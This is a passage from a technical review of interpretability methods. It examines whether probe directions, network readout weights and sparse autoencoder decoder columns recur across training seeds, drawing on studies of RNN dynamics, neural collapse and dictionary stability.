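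Redundancy and noise are hard to tell apart because both make the weights unstable in directions where the activations vary little. The two units differ only by their noise, so the direction (0.71, −0.71) has a variance of 0.01. Changing the weights along this direction shifts weight from one unit to the other with little effect on the probe's accuracy.

A common check is to remove the probe's direction from the activations and see whether a second probe still succeeds, but this can make a layer seem to represent a variable twice when it does so only once. In the numerical example with one loud direction, the least-squares probe lies almost entirely along the quiet one. Removing the probe's direction leaves the loud direction nearly intact, and a second, perpendicular probe again explains 64% of the variance. The perpendicular truthfulness probes that Ying and colleagues found may partly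 reflect this effect.

Correlating the two probes' errors, which are what remains of each score after subtracting the part that the target predicts, is a better check. In the example with one loud direction, the errors correlate at 0.99 because both probes depend on the same underlying signal. In the example with two redundant units, the correlation is zero because each unit has its own noise. Real redundancy may fall between these two cases.

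An unstable weight vector is a reason to drop claims about that particular direction, but not the claim that a linear probe can predict the variable. With two classes, a given set of activations has only one class-mean difference, even when many weight vectors predict the label equally well. If the mean difference is stable across refits, it is usually the better direction to compare across replicate networks.

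## The network's own output weights

A readout direction comes from the network's trained output weights, so it has no fitting noise and, unlike a class-mean difference or a probe direction, doesn't depend on which examples a researcher collects. Moving an activation a distance t along a readout with weight vector w changes the corresponding output by exactly t‖w‖, whereas moving it along a probe direction may change nothing. But these advantages don't make a readout reproducible across training seeds, partly because some of its weights may contribute nothing to the output.

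### Weights that training never changes

Suppose an output is w·h and its target is y. The gradient of the squared error with respect to w is 2(w·h − y)h, a multiple of the activation h. Plain gradient descent therefore changes w only by adding multiples of activations that occur during training. Any component of w perpendicular to all of those activations keeps its random initial value, so it differs between seeds, but it adds nothing to any output on the training data.

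For example, suppose a layer has 64 dimensions but its activations occupy only five of them. If the initial weights are independent with variance 1/64, the component of w outside those five dimensions has a squared length of about 59/64, or 0.92. If two replicates learn the same unit vector within the five dimensions, their outputs are identical, but the cosine between their readouts is about 1/(1 + 0.92), or 0.52, even if the alignment matches the five dimensions perfectly. With initial weights a tenth as large, the cosine would be 0.99.

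Weight decay gradually removes the part of the output weights that lies outside the span of the activations, because the loss gradient is zero in those directions and doesn't restore it. Adam can add to this part, because its updates needn't be combinations of the activations. It is therefore safer to project readouts onto the principal components that hold nearly all the activation variance before comparing them.

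In classifiers that use a softmax to turn outputs into probabilities, the readouts have another arbitrary component. Adding the same vector to every class's readout shifts all the outputs equally, so the probabilities don't change. Subtracting the average readout from each class's readout removes this component.

### Aligned and oblique dynamics

The initial size of the readout can also affect the activations themselves. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023), in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, studied this in recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which repeatedly update one hidden state x(t). For a single output z(t) = w·x(t), the definition of the cosine gives

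z(t) = ρ(t) · ‖w‖ · ‖x(t)‖,

where ρ is the cosine between the readout and the state. Schuessler and colleagues call it the correlation. The task fixes the output, so if the activity can't shrink, a longer readout must have a smaller correlation with it.

They compared two initial lengths for the readout vector in networks of N neurons, 1/√N ("small") and 1 ("large"). With 512 neurons, the small readout has length 0.044. If each neuron's activity is about 1, the network's state vector has length √512, or 22.6. To produce an output of 1, the state then needs a correlation of about 1 with the small readout, but only 0.044 with the large one. A random vector would typically have a correlation of about 0.044 with the state too, so the large readout is barely related to the main activity.

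Schuessler and colleagues call a network's dynamics *aligned* when the readout correlates strongly with the leading PCs, and *oblique* when it correlates weakly. Both terms describe a single network, not alignment between networks.

In one demonstration, two networks of 256 neurons learned to produce a pair of outputs that rotate clockwise or anticlockwise, depending on an initial signal. Training changed only the recurrent weights, so the readout weights kept their random starting values.

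| | Small readouts | Large readouts |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Aligned | Oblique |
| R² of the output reconstructed from two PCs | 0.99 | 0.005 |
| PCs needed for an R² above 0.9 | At most 2 | 8 |
| PCs that hold 90% of the variance | 4 | 5 |
| Rotation in the two leading PCs | Opposite for the two signals | The same for both signals |

In the oblique network, activity in the leading PCs rotates in the same direction regardless of which way the output rotates. The activity that produces the correct output is in PCs with little variance.

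The argument depends on the activity not shrinking. A network with large readouts could solve a task with very small changes in activity, and feedforward networks do find such solutions. Schuessler and colleagues show that these solutions are unstable in recurrent networks. When they trained networks without noise on a sine wave task, large readouts led to two kinds of fragile solution, depending on the initial recurrent weights. Adding noise during training led to oblique dynamics instead.

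They then trained all the weights of 512-neuron networks on five tasks: the rotation task, a three-bit memory, a choice that depends on context, a comparison of two pulses, and sine waves of different frequencies. For each task, five networks started with small readouts and five with large ones. The small readouts grew somewhat during training but stayed much shorter than the large ones. In every task, networks with small readouts developed aligned dynamics, while those with large readouts developed oblique dynamics.

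Schuessler and colleagues also compared pairs of replicates, using Procrustes analysis to rotate one network's activity onto the other's and then measuring the remaining angle. On every task, oblique networks were less similar to one another than aligned ones. This fits the formula, because the output constrains the largest components of the activity only when the readout is correlated with them.

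The dissimilarity scores are hard to interpret in detail. The difference was greatest for the three-bit memory, but plots of those networks showed no visible qualitative difference, only noisier activity in the oblique condition. Noise may therefore account for some of the score. The scores also come from only five networks per condition.

### Initial scale and agreement across seeds

Schuessler and colleagues compared whole patterns of activity, so they don't report whether individual PCs or readouts recur. In aligned networks, the readout lies mostly within the leading PCs. This suggests that if the subspace of those PCs recurs across seeds, the readout probably does too, and analyzing either should lead to similar conclusions.

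In oblique networks, the leading PCs could agree well across seeds while the readouts agree poorly, or both could vary. The readouts are also harder to compare because they lie mostly in the low-variance directions, which Procrustes aligns least reliably. The readout's low plain cosine in the invented audit could easily come from oblique networks.

Standard software initializes readout weights to large values by default, so researchers may train oblique networks without intending to. They can easily check by comparing the number of PCs needed to reconstruct 90% of the output with the number needed to explain 90% of the variance. If the first number is much larger, the leading PCs are a poor guide to the output, however stable they are.

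Another test is to retrain with smaller initial readout weights. But changing the readout alone may not have the same effect in every network, since Schuessler and colleagues found that some differences between the regimes were less pronounced when the recurrent weights also started small.

A readout can be canonical even if it never moves from its random initial value. In the rotation task, training adjusted the hidden activity to fit two random readout vectors. If it does this the same way in every replicate, one rotation will match both the activity and the readouts.

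In an RNN, pushing the state along a readout is certain to change the output, but the change may be brief. Schuessler and colleagues pushed the states of the two rotation networks along different directions. In the oblique network, a push along a readout drove one output to about 80, when it normally stays between −1 and 1, but the network later returned to the output it would have produced without the push. A push of the same size along the first PC permanently shifted the output's timing. In the aligned network, both pushes had lasting effects.

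In *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) found another case in linear RNNs that receive a number and output it after a delay. The input, recurrent and readout weights aligned along one direction when they mainly penalised large weights. When they mainly penalised activity instead, the readout direction still seemed to hold most of the variance, but perturbations along lower-variance directions during the delay had more influence on the final output.

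### Later work on differences between recurrent networks

In 2021, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak, in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, trained 400 networks on each of three tasks and found qualitatively different solutions even among networks with identical settings. To remember the size of a pulse, for example, one network held its state nearly still and another cycled continuously. The study of aligned and oblique dynamics appeared as a preprint in July 2023, and larger experiments have since examined what makes trained RNNs differ.

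In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 RNNs on four tasks. They compared how the hidden states evolve over time, allowing for rotations, and compared the recurrent weights, allowing for reordered neurons. Harder tasks made the dynamics more alike but the weights less alike, as did stronger feature learning, in which training changes the hidden representation more. Larger networks and structural regularisation made both the dynamics and the weights more alike.

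The result for feature learning fits the earlier one, because small output weights are one way to strengthen feature learning in feedforward networks. But it may not extend to directions. Huang and colleagues found that the four factors affected hidden representations differently from dynamics, so replicates could have similar dynamics but different PCs and readouts.

*KPFlow* (2025) varied the scale of the initial recurrent weights across 500 gated recurrent units, a common kind of RNN, and found that larger initial weights led to a wider variety of learned arrangements.

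Agreement across seeds may also reflect the training method as much as the task. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) penalises each new network if earlier networks' activity linearly predicts its own. The resulting networks solve standard tasks with different geometry and dynamics, and some performed better in difficult conditions outside the training range. A direction could therefore recur in every network trained the ordinary way even though the task doesn't require it.

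Noise can make the readout itself more predictable. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics*, studied linear RNNs with noisy neurons. Let u be the input weights and S the covariance matrix of the noise. If every direction of the hidden space could solve the task equally well, the readout that lets through the least noise is

v = S⁻¹u / (uᵀS⁻¹u).

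With u = (1, 1) and equal noise in both neurons, the formula gives (0.5, 0.5). If the first neuron's noise has four times the variance, it gives (0.2, 0.8), so the readout puts more weight on the less noisy neuron. The formula resembles the one for a least-squares probe, which also divides by variance.

Vastola and Rajan find that when all the weights start small and are trained together, the input and readout weights both turn towards the least noisy direction. If several directions tie for the least noise, the initial weights determine the result, so the readout's direction depends on the seed when every neuron is equally noisy. If one direction is less noisy than the rest in every replicate, the readouts should agree up to sign, even without alignment.

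But even networks with identical readouts can differ internally. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks of 100 neurons to switch between four rhythms. The output was always the average of all the neurons, so the cosine between any two networks' readouts was 1. The networks still varied in how they switched between a given pair of rhythms. In some, different neurons became active, while in others the same neurons changed their average activity or their relative timing.

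### Why neural collapse should make readouts agree

In classifiers, long training can give the readouts a common geometry. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training image classifiers after they had almost stopped making errors on the training data. Four things happened together in the last hidden layer, which the researchers call neural collapse:

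- The activations of each class converged to their class mean.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, approached equal lengths and equal angles. With K classes, the cosine between any two approaches −1/(K − 1), which is an angle of 120° for three classes and about 96° for ten.
- Each class's readout came to point along its class mean.
- The network came to assign each input to the class with the nearest mean.

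The arrangement of class means, called a simplex, has a fixed shape but can have any size and orientation in the hidden space. If two replicates both collapse completely, a single rotation therefore maps every class mean in one network onto the direction of the same class in the other. Procrustes would find this rotation, because the activations contain only the class means. The readouts point along the class means, so the same rotation aligns them too, and the cosine for each class should be 1.

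Principal components (PCs) should become less stable. In a perfect simplex with equally common classes, the variance is the same in all K − 1 dimensions that the class means span, so it doesn't single out individual PCs within that subspace. Complete collapse would therefore make each readout a canonical direction, but only the subspace spanned by the PCs would be canonical.

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks on seven datasets with three architecture families. They varied the learning rate for each combination of dataset and architecture but didn't compare seeds, so the agreement between replicates is predicted from the geometry rather than measured. The prediction is also limited because, according to *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), a perfect simplex requires that there be at most one more class than hidden dimensions and that identical or very similar activations belong to the same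 class. GPT-2 fails the first requirement because it has far more possible next tokens than hidden dimensions. Small image classifiers often meet both requirements.

### Five collapsed networks on MNIST

In *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, Truong and Phan (2026) tested whether collapsed replicates still differ after alignment. They trained five networks on MNIST, each with five ReLU layers of 512 units and ten outputs. The seed set the initial weights and the data order. Training used cross-entropy loss for 200 epochs and squared error for another 400. They analysed each network at the epoch when its within-class variation fell below a preset threshold. This happened between epochs 335 and 360.

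They then moved each network's head, meaning its readouts and biases, into the coordinates of every other network. The network that supplies the head is the donor, and the other is the recipient. Let μ and μ′ be the mean activations of the donor and recipient, and let Q be the Procrustes rotation from donor to recipient. A donor readout w with bias b becomes

w′ = Qw and b′ = b + w·μ − w′·μ′.

The bias needs correcting because Procrustes matches activations only after subtracting each network's mean. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) notes that, under neural collapse, the biases cancel the overall mean's contribution to the outputs. An uncorrected bias would cancel the contribution of the donor's mean, but the activations now have the recipient's mean.

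When Truong and Phan applied the corrected head to the donor's own activations in the new coordinates, it reproduced the donor's outputs to within rounding error. This follows from the algebra, so it confirms the calculation but not that the two networks match. On the recipient's activations for new images, the error was about 13% for the six donor-recipient pairs among three of the networks, and between 12% and 19% for all 20 pairs.

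The part of the rotation Q that the data don't determine doesn't appear to explain the remaining error. In the three networks that Truong and Phan checked, the activations occupied only 45 to 50 of the 512 dimensions. When they replaced the undetermined part of Q with random alternatives, the outputs essentially didn't change. The donor heads had almost no weight in the undetermined dimensions, probably because training used weight decay. The remaining error also changed very little when they fitted the rotation to different samples of images.

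They next tested whether they could recognise a donor's head by its outputs. For each donor-recipient pair, they computed a "fingerprint", a 10 × 10 table of the average outputs for images of each digit, after subtracting each image's mean output. They built one fingerprint from 1,000 images as a template and another from 1,000 different images as a query, then matched each query to the closest of the recipient's four donor templates. All 20 matches were correct, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Fingerprints made only from the accuracy on each digit did no better than guessing.

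Truong and Phan tried all 120 ways of relabelling five donors, and only the true labels gave 20 correct matches, so the p-value was 1/120, or 0.0083. This is the lowest p-value this test can give with five networks, however large the differences are. With six networks, the minimum would be 1/720, or 0.0014.

### How large the remaining differences are

The fingerprints of different donors were very similar. Truong and Phan measured distance as 1 minus the cosine. Each query was at most 0.0001 from the correct template, and the closest wrong template was only about 0.006 to 0.011 away, which is a cosine of about 0.99.

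Their main analysis first subtracts the average of the recipient's four templates, which raises the typical gap between the correct template and the closest wrong one to about 1.1. The subtraction removes nearly everything the donors share. Subtracting the average from four unrelated vectors of equal length leaves any two of them with a cosine of about −1/3, which is a cosine distance of about 1.33. The size of the gap therefore shows that the leftovers point in different directions, but it doesn't show that they are large.

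The readouts may well be canonical by the cutoffs suggested earlier, which require a cosine above 0.9 rather than exactly 1. Truong and Phan don't report the cosines between aligned readouts. Similar outputs are often weak evidence of similar weights, but they are better evidence here because few of the directions that matter have very little variance. In the three networks checked, the activations had an effective dimension of 7.6 to 7.8, close to the nine that a perfect simplex would give.

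The perfect identification shows that the aligned heads are not exactly interchangeable, but it doesn't establish where the differences come from. The template and query for each pair use the same mapped head and the same rotation, so a repeatable error in that pair's alignment could identify the donor just as well as a real property of its readouts could. Building the template in one recipient and the query in another would distinguish these explanations, provided that each recipient's average was first subtracted from its fingerprints.

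The networks may also stretch the hidden space slightly differently, because their collapse was incomplete. If a general linear map removed most of the 12–19% error on new images, the networks would share their readouts up to a linear change of coordinates. If the error remained, the difference would be harder to attribute to coordinates. Neither result would show whether the difference matters for the network. Truong and Phan didn't install a donor's head in a recipient and continue training, so it is unknown whether the donor head's fingerprint would persist.

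## Decoder columns of sparse autoencoders

The decoder columns of a sparse autoencoder have no labels, so they can't be paired by class as a digit classifier's readouts can. There may be tens of thousands of them in an arbitrary order, and a second autoencoder may divide up the activations differently. The simplest experiment keeps the network fixed and retrains only the autoencoder. Both sets of columns in such a refit lie in the same activation space, so they need no alignment, and any disagreement comes from the autoencoder.

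### Matching two dictionaries

Best-match comparison pairs each column of one dictionary with the column of the other that has the highest cosine with it. One-to-one comparison uses each column only once and chooses the pairs with the highest total cosine, which the Hungarian algorithm finds efficiently. The two methods can give different pairs, as with these cosines between dictionaries A and B:

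| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Best-match comparison pairs both A1 and A2 with B1. One-to-one comparison pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because 0.80 + 0.85 is more than 0.90 + 0.10. The choice rarely matters in practice. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried both methods, 97.8% of the features matched by either were matched by both.

Most studies count two decoder columns as a match if their cosine is at least 0.7, which means an angle of at most about 46°. Paulo and Belrose use a stricter test, counting a feature as shared only if its encoder weights and decoder column both match it to the same partner with cosines of at least 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports this stricter count alongside best-match scores, but it uses absolute cosines, so it could count two opposite columns as a match.

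Two features with similar columns can still be active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compares what the two features add to the layer. Relative to the size of the first feature's contribution, the squared difference is

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the cosine between the two features' activations across inputs, and r is the ratio of the activations' overall sizes. Li accepts differences up to 0.25. The smallest possible value for a given c and ρ is 1 − c²ρ², so a pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 differs by at least 0.51, even if both features are active on exactly the same inputs. To meet Li's tolerance, the decoder cosine must be at least 0.87.

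Li also removed features from vision models and measured the change in the output. With the same tolerance, removing a feature's match reproduced the effect of removing the feature itself for 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. A cosine of 0.7 is therefore a lenient standard for calling two features the same.

### How many features recur on one network

Paulo and Belrose gave every autoencoder the same data in the same order, so only the initial weights differed. With 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia-160M, two autoencoders shared 42% of their features, compared with 30% for the larger autoencoders on Llama 3 8B. The cosine similarities fell into two groups, one for close matches and one for features with no real counterpart. Among nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in the other eight.

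Features without a counterpart can still be meaningful. One had a cosine of only 0.10 with its assigned partner in the other autoencoder, but it responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. This explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automatic test.

The overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose used more features or let more of them be active at once, and it rose with longer training. It was also higher for ReLU autoencoders, which enforce sparsity with a penalty on the sum of feature values, than for TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k largest values. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies had found over 90% of features shared on GPT-2, using smaller ReLU autoencoders. In one of these studies, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), Braun, Taylor and colleagues also trained autoencoders to preserve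 the network's output instead of rebuilding the layer's activations, and found that those features were not robust across seeds.

Gerasimov and colleagues estimated the probability that each feature reappears in another autoencoder. They took one of their 96 GPT-2 autoencoders as an anchor and, for each of its columns, calculated the fraction of the other 95 that contained a column with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The standard error of each estimate is at most about 0.05. The average probability was about 0.75, but the distribution had two peaks. About 52% of features were "stable", reappearing in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% were "unstable", reappearing in at most 5%. Elsewhere the paper gives 45% and 8% for what appears to be the same setup, so differences of a few percentage points between setups may not mean much.

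They then compared types of autoencoder with the same number of features. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a separate activation threshold for each feature.

| Type | Average active features | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
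| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The ReLU autoencoder is very stable but reconstructs the activations less accurately. But reconstruction quality doesn't determine stability. The autoencoders in the last TopK and JumpReLU rows explain the same share of variance, yet the TopK autoencoder has three times as many unstable features. So a low reappearance rate may be due to the fitting method as much as to the network.

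Longer training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. In a control with a randomly initialised GPT-2, the stable share fell sharply, so the architecture and the text alone don't produce the stable features.

### What the unstable features have in common

Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They also tended to respond to the spelling of words rather than their role in a sentence. Automatic explanations contained the word "substring" for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones, and the word "phrase" for 4% of unstable features and 32% of stable ones.

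Gerasimov and colleagues measured how much each group matters by setting some features to zero and rebuilding the activations from the rest. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, to compensate for the unstable features' lower activity. Even so, removing unstable features only slightly reduced the explained variance and modestly affected GPT-2's next-token predictions, while removing stable features damaged both much more.

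The unstable columns also filled less of the space than the stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues compared equal numbers of each using effective rank, another way of counting effective dimensions. It was 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions for unstable columns and 80–81% for stable ones. The leading subspace of one autoencoder's unstable columns also captured another autoencoder's unstable columns almost as well as the ones it was computed from.

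This is weaker evidence of shared structure than it may seem. An effective rank of 59–65% is about 450 to 500 dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would capture about 59–65% of any vector's squared length. The leading dimensions could also agree just because both autoencoders learned from the same activations. A useful control would test how well the leading subspace of the stable columns captures the unstable ones.

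A classifier trained by Gerasimov and colleagues gives better evidence that the unstable columns occupy a particular region. It learned to recognise unstable columns in one autoencoder and worked almost as well on others, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of roughly 0.7. If 10% of columns are unstable, labelling every column unstable would score 0.18.

### How different columns can describe the same plane

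Suppose part of each activation lies in a plane and can point in any direction there. An autoencoder needs at least three columns to cover the plane, because it can't subtract columns. Let dictionary A have columns at 0°, 120° and 240°, and dictionary B at 60°, 180° and 300°.

1. To rebuild the point (1, 0.87), A adds 1.5 times its column (1, 0) and 1 times its column (−0.5, 0.87).
2. To rebuild the same point, B adds 1.5 times (0.5, 0.87) and 0.5 times (0.5, −0.87).
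3. Both reconstructions are exact and use two columns. Each dictionary can rebuild every other point in the plane with at most two columns, so reconstruction error gives no reason to prefer either.
4. Every column in A is 60° from the nearest column in B, a cosine of 0.5. With a cutoff of 0.7 no column reappears, although the two dictionaries span the same plane.

The data can remove this freedom. If every activation lay along one of A's three columns, A would need one active column per input, while B would sometimes need two. A limit of one active column would then favour A. This may be why TopK autoencoders with fewer active features were more stable.

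Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 features generic directions and put the other 20 in a single plane. Each input was the sum of eight features, with an average of 1.6 from the plane. TopK autoencoders recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly with every seed, but the features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. Their learned versions still spanned subspaces that were more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

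The choice of basis probably doesn't fully explain the 25%. If an autoencoder had 20 columns pointing in random directions within the plane, there would be a 99.7% chance that at least one had a cosine above 0.7 with any given column. So either the autoencoders used very few columns for the plane, or many of the columns also pointed partly outside it. Crowding matters much less in a subspace with hundreds of dimensions, where many columns can fit without matching.

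In this artificial setting, Gerasimov and colleagues could partly recover the true features. They took inputs with exactly one active unstable feature, subtracted the contributions of the stable features and clustered what was left. The cluster centres were much closer to the true features than the learned columns were. But the method relied on knowing how many features were in the plane, and using the centres as decoder columns didn't improve the reconstruction.

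### Dictionaries rebuilt from stable features

If recurring features carry most of the information, a dictionary made only of them should work well. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the columns of several autoencoders, removed near-duplicates and built a new autoencoder from the 16,384 columns that reappeared most often. After brief training on about 2 million tokens, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary autoencoder. An autoencoder built from the columns that reappeared least often did worse than one that started from random weights and had the same brief training.

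The result shows that a dictionary can be both accurate and reproducible, but building one requires training several autoencoders first. Every selected column had a reappearance probability of at least about 0.3 before the extra training, but some fell below that afterwards. Some unstable directions therefore seem to help reconstruction, though each has little effect.

### Wider dictionaries

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) compared two seeds at each of three dictionary sizes. They used Gemini Embedding 2, a large model that turns a whole text into one vector, and counted one-to-one matches with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

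| Columns | Active features | Share matched | Number matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 91.8% | 470 |
| 4,096 | 32 | 87.0% | 3,564 |
| 32,768 | 64 | 54.5% | 17,856 |

The share of matched columns falls as the dictionary grows, but the number of matched columns rises 38-fold. Dictionary size may not be the only cause of the falling share, because the largest autoencoder also has twice as many active features.

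The effect of width differs between networks. In layer 7 of GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that increasing the width from 16,384 to 65,536 columns reduced the unstable share from 8.0% to 5.1% and barely changed the stable share. In layer 7 of Pythia-160M, the same change raised the unstable share from 6.2% to 46.8%.

### Useful descriptions or shared structure

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the network uses. The autoencoder's loss has many local minima, and different seeds reach different ones. Gerasimov and colleagues think instability often occurs because different seeds produce different columns within the same subspace, though they don't claim this explains every unstable feature.

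Peng and colleagues argue for a stronger kind of shared structure. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K directions, called atoms, from a fixed set, and that the inputs contain enough different combinations of them. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer active features, and that a smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many active features. They also prove that a dictionary too small to contain every atom will still recover the most common ones if it has the right sparsity. On this view, unmatched columns are often mixtures of atoms that a wider dictionary would separate.

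These accounts predict different results:

| Experiment | Only useful descriptions | Different bases for a shared subspace | Fixed atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add more seeds | New features keep appearing | New columns keep appearing in the same subspace | New features eventually run out in a wide enough dictionary |
| Widen the dictionary | No particular set of features needs to persist | The subspace persists, but its columns may not | Common features persist and rarer ones join them |
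| Examine unmatched columns | They need not lie in a shared subspace | They lie in a subspace that recurs | They are mixtures of columns from a wider dictionary |

In Paulo and Belrose's nine-seed experiment, the share of features unique to one autoencoder seemed to be levelling off above zero. This is evidence against a fixed list of features that a single autoencoder of that width could recover, but it fits either of the other accounts. Nine seeds are too few to establish where the share would settle if more were added.

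The evidence suggests that decoder columns persist better than principal components. About 73% of the columns in Peng and colleagues' 4,096-column Gemini dictionary had a match in every wider dictionary, up to 131,072 columns. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their columns, while the principal components shared at most 15%, with a median of 1%. This comparison is somewhat biased against PCA because it includes thousands of low-variance components, which are unlikely to be stable.

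The atomic theory may hold for some features and the choice-of-basis view for others. Peng and colleagues' proof requires that no small group of atoms can nearly cancel out. Any three directions in a plane break this condition, because some combination of them always adds up to zero. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the 20 features in Gerasimov and colleagues' plane, which are the ones their autoencoders failed to recover. Researchers still disagree about how many of a real network's features are independent enough for the theorem to apply.

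Paulo and Belrose compared individual features but not subspaces, so their results don't settle this. The stable share collapsed in an untrained GPT-2, which suggests that stable features reflect something the network learned. But their share ranged from 50% to 81% depending on the autoencoder, so the stable features of any one autoencoder aren't a definitive list.

### When the network's seed changes too

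Comparing one autoencoder from each of two networks can't show whether a difference comes from the networks or the autoencoders. A crossed design separates the two by fitting autoencoders with the same set of seeds to every network. For example, ten networks and ten autoencoder seeds give 100 autoencoders. A researcher can choose one network as the anchor and rotate the decoder columns from the other networks into its coordinates, using a rotation fitted on activations.

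| Comparison with the anchor | Number | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Same network, new autoencoder seed | 9 | The autoencoder |
| New network, same autoencoder seed | 9 | The network, though the autoencoders start from the same columns |
| New network, new autoencoder seed | 81 | Both |

Let p be the probability that a column reappears when the autoencoder is retrained with a new seed on the same network, and q the probability that it reappears when the network's seed changes too. Suppose a fraction s of replicate networks contain the direction, and an autoencoder finds it with probability p in any network that has it. Then q ≈ s·p, so s ≈ q/p. If p is 0.80 and q is 0.60, about 75% of networks contain the direction. If both are 0.20, retraining the network makes no difference, and the low agreement comes from the autoencoders.

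Like the correction for refit noise, this estimate is unreliable when p is small, and its error bar should come from resampling networks. It also requires an accurate alignment, because a poor one lowers q but not p.

The comparisons with the same autoencoder seed can reveal matches that come only from shared starting columns, as McCann's unrotated matches may have. Paulo and Belrose also learned that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma models, started from the same seed. They think this probably contributed to the good matches that another group found between layers.

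In *PhysSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) varied both kinds of seed in small networks with five hidden layers of 128 units. For each of six physics equations, such as the heat equation, they trained three networks to solve it and fitted three autoencoders with 512 columns to each network. But they matched columns only between autoencoders on the same network, so the design measures p but not q.

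The columns hardly recurred even between autoencoders trained on the same network. The mean cosine after one-to-one matching was 0.33 to 0.37, and only 1–2% of columns had a match above 0.7. The best match among 512 random columns in 128 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.27, or more if the activations occupied fewer dimensions. These autoencoders had 77 to 141 active features on average for a 128-dimensional layer, so they weren't very sparse and could rebuild the same activation in many ways. With autoencoders this unstable, we would have learned little about the networks from a crossed comparison.

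Patil and colleagues argue that the physical effects of the features are stable even though the columns aren't. They measured the fraction of the physical domain that contained 80% of the effect of removing a feature. They state that the standard deviation of this fraction across network seeds was below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but the table they cite gives values of 0.11 to 0.33. Those values may also include differences between physical quantities, but the table doesn't establish that the effects are stable across seeds.

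Peng and colleagues compared two embedding models, Gemini and Nemotron, by correlating feature activations, which needs no alignment. Between autoencoders with 131,072 columns each, they found about 11,000 pairs with a correlation of at least 0.7, or about 8% of the columns. We can't tell how much of the difference comes from the models without the same figure for two autoencoders trained on one model with different seeds.

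### From language models to small networks

Results from language models may not carry over to small networks. A small network trained on every possible input may lack an equivalent of the rare spelling features that make up much of the unstable group in GPT-2, which could make its dictionaries more stable. But its task may use the same few features on every input, and sparse autoencoders rely on features being sometimes absent. Peng and colleagues' theorem on the most common atoms assumes that each atom is sometimes active without each of the others.

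The modular-addition network probably fails this condition, because it uses all of its key frequencies for every sum. Each frequency also produces a pair of scores, a cosine and a sine, that trace a circle as the sum changes. A small dictionary could cover this circle with columns at many different angles, as in the example with dictionaries A and B. Its columns might therefore change with the autoencoder seed even though the plane containing the circle stays the same.

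Retraining the network could then replace frequency 14 with another frequency, which would remove the plane. Individual columns would be unlikely to reappear in either case, so p and q alone would not distinguish the two cases. Comparing the planes would distinguish them, because the plane for frequency 14 would recur across autoencoders trained on one network but not across networks with different key frequencies.

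## Whether a stable direction is one the network uses

Two replicates can share a direction that neither of them uses, and a network can use a direction that doesn't recur in other replicates. Here, a network uses a direction if changing its activations along that direction changes the output as claimed.

| | Changing it changes the output as claimed | Changing it has little or no effect |
|---|---|---|
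| Recurs across replicates | A digit's readout in collapsed classifiers | Spectral shape in networks that redraw fluid flow |
| Doesn't recur | u_14 in the modular-addition network | The part of a readout outside the span of the activations |

Readouts in collapsed classifiers should agree after a rotation, and moving an activation along a readout always changes that readout's output.

The spectral-shape example comes from *Readable Is Not Steerable* (Modgil, 2026), which studied 21 networks that encode images of fluid flow and draw its current or a later state. Spectral shape describes how the flow's energy is divided between large and small swirls. A linear probe's scores correlated with it at 0.97–0.99, but pushing activations along the probe direction barely changed the drawn flow. The same kind of probe reached 0.96 on an untrained encoder, so the inputs alone make this variable readable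 in almost any such network. Modgil didn't compare the vectors themselves. The flow's total energy is an even simpler case. It is half the mean squared velocity, and velocity is the input, so a direction found without labels in untrained networks already tracked it at 0.948.

The direction u_14 is specific to one training run, but deleting its frequency along with the other four reduces that network's performance to chance. The linear autoencoder in *From Plato to Aristotle* is a milder case. Its hidden coordinates can differ between runs, and each output layer works only with its own network's coordinates, but a linear alignment would make the coordinates from different runs match.

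The last combination is the leftover part of a readout described earlier. This part depends on the seed but adds nothing to any output on the training data.

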